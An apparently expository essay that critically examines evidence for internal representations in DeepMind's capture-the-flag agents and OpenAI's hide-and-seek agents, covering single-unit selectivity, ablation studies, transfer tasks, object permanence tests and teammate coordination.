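A one-split tree can end up following this rule of always answering "no". Training picks the split that makes the two groups most uniform, but "no" may still be the more common answer in both. For example, if "yes" makes up 10% of the steps above the cutoff and 1% of those below it, the tree predicts "no" on both sides.

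The table below compares how well four invented units detect a fact that is true on 2% of steps. The hit rate is the share of those steps that the rule detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. The F1 score is 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate).

| Unit | Hits (of 9,000) | False alarms (of 441,000) | Accuracy | Hit rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
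| A (always "no") | 0 | 0 | 98% | 0% | none | 0% |
| B | 4,500 | 4,500 | 98% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 8,550 | 8,550 | 98% | 95% | 50% | 66% |
| D | 8,820 | 180 | 99.9% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

All four units pass the threshold. A, B and C have the same accuracy, even though A detects nothing and C detects nearly every case. Only D fits the description "if and only if".

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 ways of scoring how well a concept describes a unit. They took units with a known best description and corrupted the concept labels, either by deleting half of the "yes" labels at random or by adding enough false ones to double the number of "yes" labels. A sound score should fall in both cases. Accuracy fell noticeably for only 24% of the units after the deletions and for 70% after the additions. AUC did well on the deletions but fell for only 59%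 of the units after the additions. Five scores passed both tests, including F1 and the correlation between label and activation. The failures came mostly from rare concepts, and in simulations nearly all the scores could detect added labels if the concept was present in more than 10% of the inputs.

For the FTW agent, a rule that always answers "no" passes only if the fact is true less than 3% of the time, or nine seconds of a five-minute game. The threshold is still lenient for facts that are true somewhat more often. If a fact is true 5% of the time, a unit with no false alarms can miss 60% of the steps where it is true and still pass. If the fact is true 20% of the time, the unit can miss 15% of those steps.

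The base rate is probably not a problem for "my teammate has the flag". In matches without opponents, two FTW agents captured 37 flags on average, so they spent much of their time carrying one. Playing against Bot 3 would have slowed them down, but even ten four-second runs by the teammate would take up 13% of a game. A unit that is right 97% of the time would then have to detect most of these runs.

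This concern is more serious for "my flag is taken". With its normal tagging accuracy, the FTW agent won practically all of its games against Bot 3, so the bots may seldom have held its flag for long. For the same reason, the agent may rarely have been waiting to reappear. But a few failed attempts per game would be enough to exceed nine seconds. Jaderberg and colleagues don't give the base rates.

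There is other evidence for the unit that follows the agent's own flag. The neural response maps, which compare each unit's average activation for "yes" and "no", also picked out a single unit for whether an opponent held that flag. A fact's rarity doesn't inflate the difference between these averages, so the unit very likely responds to the event. It is still unknown how often the unit misses the event or responds without it. The base rate of each fact, and each unit's hit rate and precision, would show how reliable the units are.

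Base rates also complicate the comparison between four units and two. Jaderberg and colleagues recorded each agent in its own games. The self-play agent was weaker, so the bots probably took its flag more often, and the threshold is harder to pass for more frequent events. Part of the difference may therefore come from the games, as with the probe scores. The late appearance of the teammate unit is harder to explain this way, because the teammate probably carried the flag more often as the agent improved, which would have made the threshold harder to pass.

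### The comparison with concept cells

A concept cell is a neuron that responds to one person or thing across many different pictures. The best-known example responded to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. A concept cell is similar to a "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one person.

*Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* analyses recordings of this kind from eight patients. In a first session, the experimenters showed the patients varied pictures and recorded 343 signals from single neurons and 650 signals that mixed several neurons. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture. Those 132 responded to about three pictures on average, and 51 of them responded to exactly one. In a second session, the experimenters showed many different pictures of the same people and objects to test whether a neuron responded to the person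 or only to one photograph.

The evidence from the FTW agent is better than the evidence for the Jennifer Aniston neuron in that it covers many more inputs. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) notes that the neuron was tested on only about 100 images, and that by one estimate 50 to 150 other images would also have activated it. Jaderberg and colleagues had 450,000 moments of play for each unit, although all of them came from games against the same kind of bot.

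The evidence is weaker in another respect. A concept cell is remarkable because it responds the same way to pictures that look quite different. A teammate with the flag can also look different or be out of sight, but the flag display on the agent's screen always shows a given status the same way. A unit that had learned to respond only to this display would therefore respond consistently without detecting anything about the teammate. The comparison doesn't include a test like the patients' second session. Such a test would vary the teammate's appearance and exclude the flag display.

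### Whether selective units matter to the network

Jaderberg and colleagues report no experiment in which they removed any of the selective units, so it is unknown whether the agent would play differently without them. Research on other networks gives no clear reason to expect that it would.

Some of the strongest evidence against the importance of selective units came from DeepMind itself, in the same year. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied networks that classify images. Neil Rabinowitz, like Morcos, worked on both this study and the capture-the-flag study. For each unit, they calculated

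selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class of images that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. They then fixed the unit's activation at zero and measured how much worse the network became.

Removing a unit tests how important it is to the network. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was only 0.095. In one that recognises small photographs of animals and vehicles, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, while later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and Barrett (2018) conclude in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, their account for general readers, that "cat neurons" are no more important than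 units with a confusing pattern of activity.

It is uncertain how far this applies to the flag units. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for the classes the network had to name, and they caution that their results may not hold for units selective for other features. "My teammate has the flag" is such a feature, since the FTW agent never has to report it. Gale and colleagues also criticise the selectivity index. A unit with an average activation of 0.1 for cats and 0.001 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.98, even if it responds to only one cat in ten. They calculated hit rates and false alarms for units in an image classifier and found that even the most selective were poor object detectors. The flag units, or at least the teammate unit, may be far more selective than anything in the networks that Morcos and colleagues tested.

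Another objection is that overall performance is the wrong thing to measure. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that distinguishes 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy dropped by 23% on youth hostels and 15% on bedrooms. Removing more selective units tended to reduce accuracy more on the class most affected. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, calls this relationship significant but fairly weak, with a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant. Similarly, removing the teammate unit could leave the FTW agent's win rate unchanged but alter what the agent does while its teammate is carrying the flag.

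The closest precedent for the flag units is a "sentiment neuron" in a network trained to predict text. The network was recurrent, like the FTW agent's cores, and it developed a single unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative without being trained to. Leavitt and Morcos cite a later study in which Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit and found that the network could still detect sentiment almost as well, so other units evidently carried the same information. The FTW agent's flag units could also have near-copies, which a one-split tree wouldn't reveal.

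*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that removing a unit from a trained network also cannot show whether the network needed to learn a selective unit in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained image classifiers with a penalty on selectivity. The networks worked largely without selective units, and some performed better. So the FTW agent could plausibly have kept representing its teammate's status across many units, as it did after 45,000 games, and played just as well.

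Recent studies of game-playing agents test single units more directly, but not conclusively. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a unit in an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. The unit was active when the craft was to the right of the landing pad. When the researchers moved the craft to the left, the unit's activation fell from 4.00 to −4.48 and the agent fired a different engine. Because they moved the craft rather than changing the unit directly, the agent may have switched engines because of other units that also responded to the new position.

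Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed units from agents that play the video game Pong. When the image-processing layers kept their random initial weights, the agents learned to play with as few as 1 to 11 active units out of 64 in the next layer. Removing those units reduced an agent to the level of random play. In agents whose image-processing layers also learned, nearly all 64 units were active. The FTW agent's image-processing layers learned too, so Norton's result gives little reason to expect that the FTW agent depends on a handful of units. Norton also chose the units because they were active, not because they responded to a particular event.

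The clearest effects of removing selective units come from networks that learned a game or puzzle without playing for reward. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used decision trees, as DeepMind had done, to describe units in a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Each tree could check up to four conditions on the board in sequence, and the trees described 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer well. The researchers then removed the units that responded to a pattern of pieces that makes a certain move legal. For squares outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell by 0.062 on average when that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.031 when a different pattern did. The units thus mattered most for their own pattern, but the network usually still found the move, so other units must have contributed.

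*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports a much sharper effect. The test used puzzle boards on which two cells could each be filled in straight away. Removing the unit or units tied to one cell lowered the probability of its correct digit by 0.59 but hardly changed the network's output for the other cell's digit.

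## OpenAI's transfer tasks for hide-and-seek agents

Baker and colleagues wrote five transfer tasks for their hide-and-seek agents. Four required the agents to learn something new. In the fifth, Object Counting, the researchers read an answer from the agent's hidden state, as DeepMind had done with its probes.

In its post on the experiment, OpenAI also describes problems with two alternatives to tracking training by reward and skill ratings. Judging behaviour by eye becomes harder as the games grow. Statistics from the game engine, such as how far the boxes have moved, are ambiguous. An agent that pushes a box two metres into a doorway gets the same figure as one that pushes it two metres across an empty floor. Researchers could count boxes in doorways, but they would have to know in advance that doorways matter, and they would need another statistic for every new tactic.

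OpenAI therefore chose a few abilities it thought agents might eventually acquire, such as remembering an object that has gone out of sight, and designed tasks that require them.

### Three starting points for the same tasks

The tasks use the same kinds of objects, observations and actions as hide-and-seek, so a network trained on the game can start on them directly. Baker and colleagues compared it with two others. One had random weights and learned each task from scratch. The other had trained by count-based exploration, a method that rewards an agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. A common form of this reward is

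r = 1 / √N(s),

where N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s. The first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1.

The count-based agent helps separate the effect of competition from the effect of experience with objects. A hide-and-seek agent may beat a fresh network simply because it has spent a long time among boxes and ramps and has learned how a box moves when dragged. The count-based agent has had this experience too, but without competing against anyone, so a lead over it would be better evidence that competition taught the hide-and-seek agent something useful.

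Before each new task, the researchers reset the final layers of the policy and value networks to random weights but kept the learned weights in the rest of the network, including the recurrent layer. The policy's final layers turn the network's internal state into a choice of action, so the agent began each task unable to carry out its old tactics, even with the earlier layers intact.

OpenAI's researchers ran most of the comparisons with three random seeds, meaning three training runs that differ only in their random numbers, and used six for one of the building tasks, Construction From Blueprint. Three runs are very few, so one network could do better than another by luck. Even if the starting network made no difference, all three runs of the hide-and-seek network would beat all three runs of another network in one case out of 20, because there are 20 equally likely ways to pick which three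 of the six runs rank highest. With six runs for each network, the chance of this falls to one in 924. Across the four tasks with three runs and the one with six, the chance of at least one such result by luck is 19%.

### Object Counting

Baker and colleagues designed Object Counting to measure object permanence, the understanding that objects continue to exist when they are out of sight. The agent cannot move. It watches six boxes, each of which goes left or right at random until a wall hides it. For many steps after the last box has disappeared, a small classifier has to predict from the agent's hidden state how many boxes went to each side. The agent's weights were frozen, so only the classifier learned during the test.

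Object Counting is grouped with the transfer tasks, but it is a probe, because the researchers froze the agent's network and trained only a classifier. Training the whole agent could have taught it whatever memory the task requires, so freezing it tests what its recurrent layer already does when a box disappears. The researchers also froze a randomly weighted network and trained only its classifier, which gave them an untrained baseline. The long wait makes the test harder for this network because it keeps only a fading trace of its input.

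To interpret a score, one has to know how well a classifier could do with no information about the boxes. The number of boxes on the left can be anything from zero to six, and a classifier that chose among these seven answers at random would be right 14% of the time. But some answers are far more common than others. If each box is equally likely to go either way, independently of the rest, the probability that k of the six go left is

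P(k) = C(6, k) / 2⁶,

where C(6, k) is the number of ways to choose k boxes out of six. Exactly three boxes go left in 20 of the 64 possible cases, so a classifier that always answers "three" is right 31% of the time. Training will lead a classifier to this answer even if the hidden state contains nothing about the boxes. An accuracy of 30% is about twice the rate of random guessing, but it would be no evidence of memory at all.

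Above that level, accuracy rises in uneven steps. Suppose that the hidden state reliably encodes where some of the boxes went and nothing about the others. The classifier can do no better than assume the most likely split for the boxes it knows nothing about:

| Boxes encoded in the hidden state | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 31% |
| 2 or 3 | 38% |
| 4 or 5 | 50% |
| 6 | 100% |

Remembering where one box went does not improve an agent's accuracy. Of the other five, two or three are most likely to have gone left, each with a probability of 31%, so the agent's best guess is still right only 31% of the time. An agent that loses track of just one box is right 50% of the time, compared with 100% if it remembers all six. An agent with modest accuracy could therefore remember most of what it saw.

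A high accuracy would not mean that the agent counts. As with the two stray flags, the classifier could do the combining itself, here by adding up six separate traces, one for each box. If s is the sum, a linear classifier can give each answer k the score

ks − k²/2,

which is highest for the k closest to s. The same classifier would work if the network kept a running total, so the test can't distinguish the two.

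It is also hard to infer object permanence from a correct count. A network could remember that three boxes went left without representing them as still behind the left-hand wall. In this task the two facts always go together, so a correct count doesn't show whether the network represents the second. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) defines object permanence as acting as though objects continue to exist while the agent cannot perceive them. An agent that is unable to move cannot show this. Researchers could get closer to the definition by releasing the agent after the wait and rewarding it for reaching the side with more boxes.

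### Four tasks that the agent had to learn

In the other tasks the agent could move, and the researchers fine-tuned the whole network.

*Lock and Return* takes place in an area with six randomly generated rooms and one box. The agent has to find the box, lock it and go back to where it started. Baker and colleagues wanted to measure whether it can remember its starting position while doing something else. The simulator gives the agent its own position as numbers, so it only needs to remember its first pair of coordinates to know where to return, though it also has to find its way through the rooms.

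*Sequential Lock* is more demanding. Four boxes stand in three rooms that have no doors, and each room has a ramp for getting over the walls. The agent has to lock the boxes in a particular order that it isn't told, and a box locks only when its turn has come, so the agent has to find the order by trial and error. Remembering which boxes it has already tried makes the search faster but isn't essential. If the agent can tell which boxes are locked and tries the others at random, it needs ten attempts on average. If it also avoids repeating a failed attempt until the next box has locked, it needs seven. Since each attempt may involve a trip over a wall, an agent that is good with ramps could easily beat one that has a better memory.

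The other two tasks test whether agents have any skill or internal representation that helps them handle objects. In *Construction From Blueprint*, an open room contains eight cubic boxes and one to four marked sites, and the agent must put a box on each site. In *Shelter Construction*, the agent has three long boxes and five cubic ones and must build a shelter around a cylinder that doesn't move. Of the five tasks, Shelter Construction is the most similar to what hiders do in the game, so one would expect hide-and-seek training to help most with it.

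### Small gains, and none where they seemed most likely

The results did not follow this expectation:

| Task | Result of the agent trained on hide-and-seek |
|---|---|
| Object Counting | Slightly worse than the count-based agent |
| Lock and Return | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Sequential Lock | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Construction From Blueprint | Slightly better than both baselines |
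| Shelter Construction | Same final reward as training from scratch, but slightly slower learning |

OpenAI concedes that playing hide-and-seek did not "drastically improve performance or convergence time". On three tasks, the hide-and-seek agents did better than the other agents, including the count-based one, so competition may have taught them something beyond familiarity with the simulator. The evidence is strongest for Construction From Blueprint, which had six seeds. Lock and Return and Sequential Lock had three seeds each, so a slight difference on either could easily be luck.

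The agent trained without competition did best on Object Counting. So even if the hide-and-seek agent clearly beat the random network, that would not show that agents learn to remember vanished boxes from hiding and seeking in particular. They may learn it better from a reward for exploration. In one version of count-based exploration that OpenAI tried, the state consisted only of the boxes' positions, so the agent earned its reward by moving boxes to places where they had rarely been. This gives the agent good reason to keep track of all the boxes, whereas a hider can ignore those that block nobody's view.

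### The same tests at six stages of training

Baker and colleagues also fine-tuned agents from different points in the hide-and-seek training, which went through six phases. At first, hiders ran away and seekers chased them. Hiders then learned to build forts, and seekers learned to use ramps to get in. In the fourth phase, hiders put the ramps out of reach during the preparation time. Seekers then learned to "surf" by climbing onto a box and moving it while standing on top. Finally, hiders learned to lock all the boxes before the seekers could use them.

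If agents develop an ability gradually during the game, those from later phases should do better on the task that tests it. This happened on Lock and Return, where performance improved by 20% from the first phase to the last. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents' memory improved with training. Later phases do require agents to remember more, since they have to fetch boxes and ramps and get back to their fort in time. But agents from the sixth phase have also trained for much longer than those from the first, and they may simply be better at getting through rooms. The researchers could have tested whether memory improved by comparing Lock and Return with a version that keeps the starting point visibly marked. An agent that had only become better at navigating would improve equally on both.

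In Object Counting, by contrast, agents from the first phase, which had not yet learned to use boxes, did best, and accuracy then declined. This is surprising because boxes become more important to both teams from the second phase onwards. Agents may have had less need to remember boxes once they had learned to lock them in place, or the 256-unit recurrent layer may have begun to store other things that mattered more for winning. Nobody has tested either idea. The decline shows that agents can get much better at a game full of hidden objects while their hidden states become less informative about those objects, at least for this classifier.

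Results on the two building tasks showed no clear trend from phase to phase, even though agents from the last phase had built many forts and agents from the first had built none. This is better evidence that the agents failed to reuse their building skills than the comparison with untrained networks, because these agents differ mainly in how long they had trained in the same game.

### Why building skills failed to carry over

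OpenAI was sure that the agents could place boxes precisely, because they did so during the game. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned skills in a form that was "entangled and difficult to fine-tune". They also distinguish between features and skills. A feature is something the network computes from its input, such as the distance to the nearest box, while a skill is a way of acting, such as dragging the box into a doorway. They conjecture that hide-and-seek training helped on three tasks because the agents could reuse features, and that gains on the other two would have required reusing skills, which is much harder.

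The results by phase partly support this. If agents from the first phase did about as well on Construction From Blueprint as later ones, most of their advantage over an untrained network must have come from something they learned before they could build, which may well be useful features. But features such as the positions of boxes should be just as useful for building a shelter, where the advantage disappeared. The conjecture doesn't explain why one building task needs only features and the other needs skills. Without a way to tell in advance which tasks belong in which group, grouping them this way describes the results more than it tests the conjecture.

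Baker and colleagues did not measure entanglement either. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) later described the idea more precisely in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, which distinguishes between two faults. A representation is fractured if the network has separate mechanisms for what should be one ability, and entangled if abilities that should be independent affect each other. In hide-and-seek, an agent with a fractured representation might have one mechanism for dragging a box to a doorway and another for dragging it to a ramp, so that neither helps when the target is a mark on the floor. If its representation were entangled, training it to place boxes more accurately might also disturb how it finds its way around.

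Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from very small networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so researchers can display each unit's output across all possible inputs as an image. They compared a network evolved through an open-ended search with one trained in the usual way to draw the same skull. The two pictures were the same, but the trained network was far more disorganised inside. When the researchers varied individual weights, the evolved networks were much better at changing one aspect of the picture while preserving the rest. Identical behaviour can therefore rest on representations that differ greatly in how easy they are to adapt. The comparison doesn't show that game-playing agents have this problem, and Kumar and colleagues present the wider claim as a hypothesis.

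Forgetting is a better-tested explanation. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* that an agent's actions affect what it experiences. Early in a new task, it sees only the situations it can already reach. If its old skill applies to later situations, training on the early ones can destroy the skill before the agent can use it.

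They demonstrated this with a simulated robot arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and push another object around a wall, all in one attempt. The network already knew how to do the last two steps. Ordinary fine-tuning made it forget them while it was learning the first two, and its progress was "virtually indistinguishable" from that of a network that started from scratch. The researchers then added a penalty for departing from the original network in situations it had trained on:

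penalty = average over stored situations s of KL(π₀(s) ‖ π(s)).

π₀(s) and π(s) are the probabilities that the original and current networks give to each action, and KL is a standard measure of how much they differ. The penalty kept training from erasing the skill before the robot could reuse it, and the robot completed all four steps in 80% of attempts.

The same thing could have happened in Shelter Construction. An agent that starts with random final layers will rarely produce a half-built shelter, which is when its experience of closing gaps would help. By the time it gets that far, fine-tuning may have overwritten the relevant part of the network. That would explain why the agent learned no faster than one trained from scratch and reached the same reward. The researchers could have checked by periodically pausing fine-tuning, restoring the old final layers and putting the agent back into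 hide-and-seek. If it lost the ability to build forts long before it learned to build shelters, forgetting would be the likely cause.

Forgetting and entanglement overlap as explanations. Wołczyk and colleagues attribute the loss to interference, in which training on one situation changes how the network acts in another, and this can happen only because the same weights serve both. Researchers can solve the problem by making the agent rehearse its old behaviour if forgetting is the main cause, but rehearsing a skill that is tied to the details of hide-and-seek will preserve it in a form that is useless elsewhere. OpenAI hoped that agents would learn more general skills in more varied environments, which would address this second problem.

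Baker and colleagues replaced the agents' final layers, which may also be part of the reason the test found so little sign of reusable skills. In *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, Campos, Sprechmann and colleagues (2021) argue that copying a network's weights is not enough for efficient transfer in difficult tasks, and that the old behaviour itself is valuable because an agent can use it to explore. Their agents found better solutions when they could use behaviour they had learned earlier, often even if it didn't suit the new task. A hide-and-seek agent that could still drag boxes together at the start would come across shelter-like arrangements much sooner than one that acts at random. OpenAI's agents lost this ability when their final layers were replaced, before they began training on the new tasks. The test was therefore better suited to detecting reusable features than reusable skills.

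None of these explanations applies to Object Counting. The agent didn't train on the task, so it could not forget anything, and it didn't need to act. If its score was lower than the count-based agent's for any reason other than chance, its hidden state must have held less information about the boxes, or held it in a form that was harder for the classifier to use.

### Later tests of object permanence

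Researchers have since tested object permanence in other trained agents, with mixed results. In *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay*, Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues (2019) trained agents on Cache, a version of hide-and-seek in which one agent hides an object in a furnished room and another looks for it. These agents see images, so they have to recognise objects for themselves. A linear classifier then used the agent's recurrent state to predict where a moving object was after it had become completely hidden. It was right 64% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the best alternative network. For predicting whether one object was inside another or behind it, the figures were 71.5% and 63.4%.

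This test measures how well a network identifies the current position of an object that was moving when it disappeared, which is closer to object permanence than counting past departures. But much of the performance doesn't depend on playing Cache, since another network came within five percentage points. The Cache agents had also practised predicting the next image from the current image and an action, so they did not learn only from the game's reward.

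Weihs and colleagues also tested the seeker's behaviour by turning it away from an object, making the object vanish and letting the seeker continue. The seeker was more likely to turn back towards where the object had been than a control agent that had not seen it. The difference in log-odds was 0.08, with a margin of error of 0.02. If the control agent turned each way equally often, the seeker would have turned back 52% of the time instead of 50%. The effect is statistically clear but tiny, and a slight bias towards the place where the object was last visible would be enough to produce it.

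Stricter behavioural tests have had mostly negative results. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave the same kinds of task to trained agents and to children aged four to seven. In one, the player watches a reward fall into one of several holes and must then go to that hole. In another, based on experiments with chicks, the reward rolls to one side of an arena and disappears behind a wall. Each task has a control version with the same layout, but the reward stays visible. The researchers also programmed a simple agent that approaches any reward it can see and walks around obstacles, but has no memory.

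The table gives the share of tasks that each player solved. Dreamer 3 scored highest overall among the trained agents. It learns to predict how its surroundings will change, and it had practised the control versions.

| Player | Holes, reward visible | Holes, reward hidden | Rolling reward, visible | Rolling reward, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 71% | 69% | 71% | 68% |
| Dreamer 3 | 70% | 6% | 41% | 21% |
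| Programmed agent without memory | 58% | 4% | 68% | 49% |
| Random agents | 9% | 3% | 7% | 3% |

In the task with holes, Dreamer 3 did as well as the children when it could see the reward and almost always failed when it could not. The control version shows that it could reach a hole. In the task with the rolling reward, it solved 21% of the hidden versions, far more than the random agents, but the programmed agent solved 49% without any memory. Success on a task with a hidden object is therefore weak evidence of object permanence unless researchers know how well an agent without object permanence would do. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* calls an agent a "fraudster" if its behaviour looks like object permanence but has another source.

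Object Counting has no matching version in which the boxes stay visible. If a classifier did poorly even with all six boxes visible, the problem would be in how the network represents numbers of boxes, and a low score with hidden boxes would be little evidence about memory.

The negative results leave the question open for hide-and-seek agents. Half of the agents that Voudouris and colleagues tested used PPO, the same learning algorithm as OpenAI's, but they trained for only two to ten million steps. OpenAI's agents had trained for about 32 billion steps by the time they learned to defend against ramps. Several agents in the later study also failed most of the basic tasks, in which nothing was hidden, so their failures with hidden rewards are uninformative.

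### Five tasks without another player

All five of OpenAI's tasks are for a single agent. The network still has inputs for other players, but Baker and colleagues set them to zero. Suppose two hiders handle boxes and navigate equally well, but only one keeps track of seekers it can no longer see. That hider could not use its extra knowledge in these tasks, so the researchers would have no reason to expect different scores. The results, good or bad, are therefore not evidence about what an agent knows of its teammates or opponents.

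This includes Shelter Construction, despite its resemblance to the game. In hide-and-seek, hiders build a fort because seekers are looking for them, and a good fort depends on where the seekers can go and what they can see. Shelter Construction has no seeker, and an agent can learn to surround the cylinder with boxes as a purely geometric problem. Testing how hiders divide their work would require a second hider, and testing whether a hider knows what a seeker can see would require a seeker.

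Knowledge about opponents might even have hurt performance. When a hider in the game sees no other players, the seekers are still somewhere nearby. If the network processed the zeroed inputs in a similar way, an agent that had learned to guard against unseen seekers might have kept protecting itself instead of attending to the cylinder. The results are not enough to check this.

Cache has an opponent, but it offers little evidence that agents learn about their opponents. Before choosing a hiding place, the hider runs a simulated seeker through its internal map of the room and counts the steps the seeker takes to find the object. Weihs and colleagues built this procedure into the agent because they saw little evidence that ordinary recurrent networks could reason this way. The hider learned the map and how the simulated seeker moves, but it didn't have to discover that considering the seeker's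 point of view is useful.

OpenAI could have tested knowledge of another player with a small change to Object Counting. Instead of six boxes, a seeker would walk behind the left or right end of the wall, and a classifier would predict which side it was on from the frozen hider's hidden state. Guessing would be right half the time. Success with boxes would not guarantee success here, because boxes and players enter the network through separate inputs and matter to a hider for different reasons. If the seeker kept moving behind the wall and sometimes switched sides, the classifier could do well only if the hidden state also reflected where a seeker is likely to go next.

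## What behaviour towards teammates adds in both games

OpenAI's transfer tasks had no other players, but researchers also studied how agents behaved towards their teammates in the games. Unlike a probe, behaviour can reveal which information an agent uses, because the agent's actions depend only on that information. But the same action can come from a detailed expectation about the teammate or from a fixed habit that happens to suit a team of two.

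### Behaviour clusters and teammate following

Jaderberg and colleagues analysed the FTW agent's play without deciding in advance which behaviours to look for. They cut recorded games into two-second clips of 30 steps and described each step by 56 yes-or-no features from the game engine, such as whether the teammate was visible and who held each flag. They trained a network to compress each clip into 128 numbers, then used a statistical method to sort the compressed clips into 32 clusters. Many clusters matched recognisable tactics, including defending the home base, following the teammate, and "base camping", or waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear.

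The features behind "teammate following" record whether the teammate is near, in view or in the same room, but not where it is heading. Two agents running down the same corridor to the same flag could be assigned to this cluster even if neither took notice of the other. To show that one was following, researchers would have to check whether it turned when its teammate turned.

The clusters also describe one agent at a time. *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that finds behaviour clusters jointly for the whole group and for each agent, using only recordings of play, and applies it to OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents. The method can show which individual behaviours tend to occur together, but not whether one agent's behaviour causes another's.

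Teammate following became very common midway through the FTW agent's training and then mostly disappeared. In DeepMind's 2019 post, Jaderberg and colleagues attribute this decline to agents learning to cooperate in a more complementary way. That may be right, but an agent that had stopped paying attention to its teammate would also follow it less.

Following peaked at about the same time as the single unit for "my teammate has the flag" appeared, at around 200,000 games. The timing alone does not show that the agent used the unit to decide when to follow. Probes could decode the same fact long before following peaked, and the fully trained agent still had the unit when it had largely given up following. Other changes also came at about the same time. The agent's rating passed that of strong human players at around 180,000 games, and its mix of behaviours was closest to that of people at 200,000.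 To test whether the unit influenced following, researchers would have to fix its activation in an agent from that period and see whether the agent followed its teammate less.

### Fetching flags without opponents

A better test of whether agents work well together is a game called fetch, which is capture the flag without opponents. Jaderberg and colleagues had pairs of identical agents play 10,000 matches of it on new indoor maps:

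| Pair of agents | Flags captured per match |
|---|---|
| FTW agent, trained only on fetch | 44 |
| FTW agent | 37 |
| FTW agent without the two-timescale core, trained only on fetch | 30 |
| FTW agent without the two-timescale core | 23 |
| Population-trained agent rewarded with Quake's points | 14 |
| Scripted bots | 14 |
| Self-play agent rewarded with Quake's points | 9 |

The self-play agent had only played with copies of itself, and its partner in fetch was another copy, yet it captured the fewest flags. Familiarity with a partner's habits was therefore not enough to do well. The agents that captured 14 and 23 flags differed only in their rewards, so that improvement came from letting agents develop their own rewards. The two-timescale core accounts for the rise from 23 to 37, which Jaderberg and colleagues attribute to a coordination strategy that the simpler versions didn't learn.

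The rules of capture the flag determine how much coordination can add. Let T be the time it takes to get from one base to the other. A player on its own has to go there and back for every flag, so it captures one every 2T. A second player that follows the first adds nothing, since there is only one flag to carry. But if the second player waits in the opponents' base, the flag reappears there when the first player makes a capture, and the second can pick it up immediately. The first player then walks back while the second carries the flag home. The pair captures a flag every T, twice the rate of one player alone.

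The FTW agent captured 1.6 times as many flags as the version without the two-timescale core (37 to 23), so the relay could explain the whole lead. Base camping is the main part of the relay, and Jaderberg and colleagues observed it only in agents with the two-timescale core. But these agents may also have navigated the maze faster. Jaderberg and colleagues tested only pairs, and a match with a single player would help separate the two explanations. If one FTW agent captured 18 or 19 flags, two of them would be running an almost perfect relay, but if it captured 30, the second agent would be contributing little.

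Two teammates can run a perfect relay without knowing anything about each other. Suppose both follow the same rule: "If you have the flag, take it home; otherwise, go to the opponents' base and wait." Both run to the flag at the start, one takes it, and from then on they alternate. Neither has to know where the other is, or even that it exists, and each can learn the rule from reward alone.

### Playing with people

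In fetch, each agent's partner was a copy of itself. To test the agents with unfamiliar partners, Jaderberg and colleagues invited 40 people with experience of first-person games to a series of tournaments. They put people and agents together at random, as teammates and as opponents, without telling players who was human or allowing them to communicate. Two people captured 16 fewer flags per game on average than two FTW agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams had a 5% chance of winning. Jaderberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents can cooperate with teammates they have never met. Lu (2019), in *DeepMind's AI gamer is a better teammate than human players*, adds that mixed teams also outperformed pairs of people.

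A strong player improves almost any team, however, even if it ignores its partner. The rating system that Jaderberg and colleagues used shows how far this alone could go. It treats a team's strength as the sum of its players' ratings, and the probability that one team beats another is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where D is the first team's total rating minus the second's. If a mixed team beats two agents 5% of the time, an agent's rating must be about 510 points higher than a person's. The mixed team is then also 510 points ahead of two people and should beat them in about 95% of games, leaving draws aside. Mixed teams would have to do better than this to show that the agents were good at cooperating with people as well as good at the game.

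In a survey, participants rated the capture-the-flag agents as more collaborative than the human players. They didn't know which teammates were agents, so the ratings don't reflect surprise that a machine could cooperate. But participants may have favoured teammates who captured many flags, and the human players couldn't talk to each other, as they normally would to coordinate. Comparing ratings from games with similar scores would show how much of the agents' lead came from winning.

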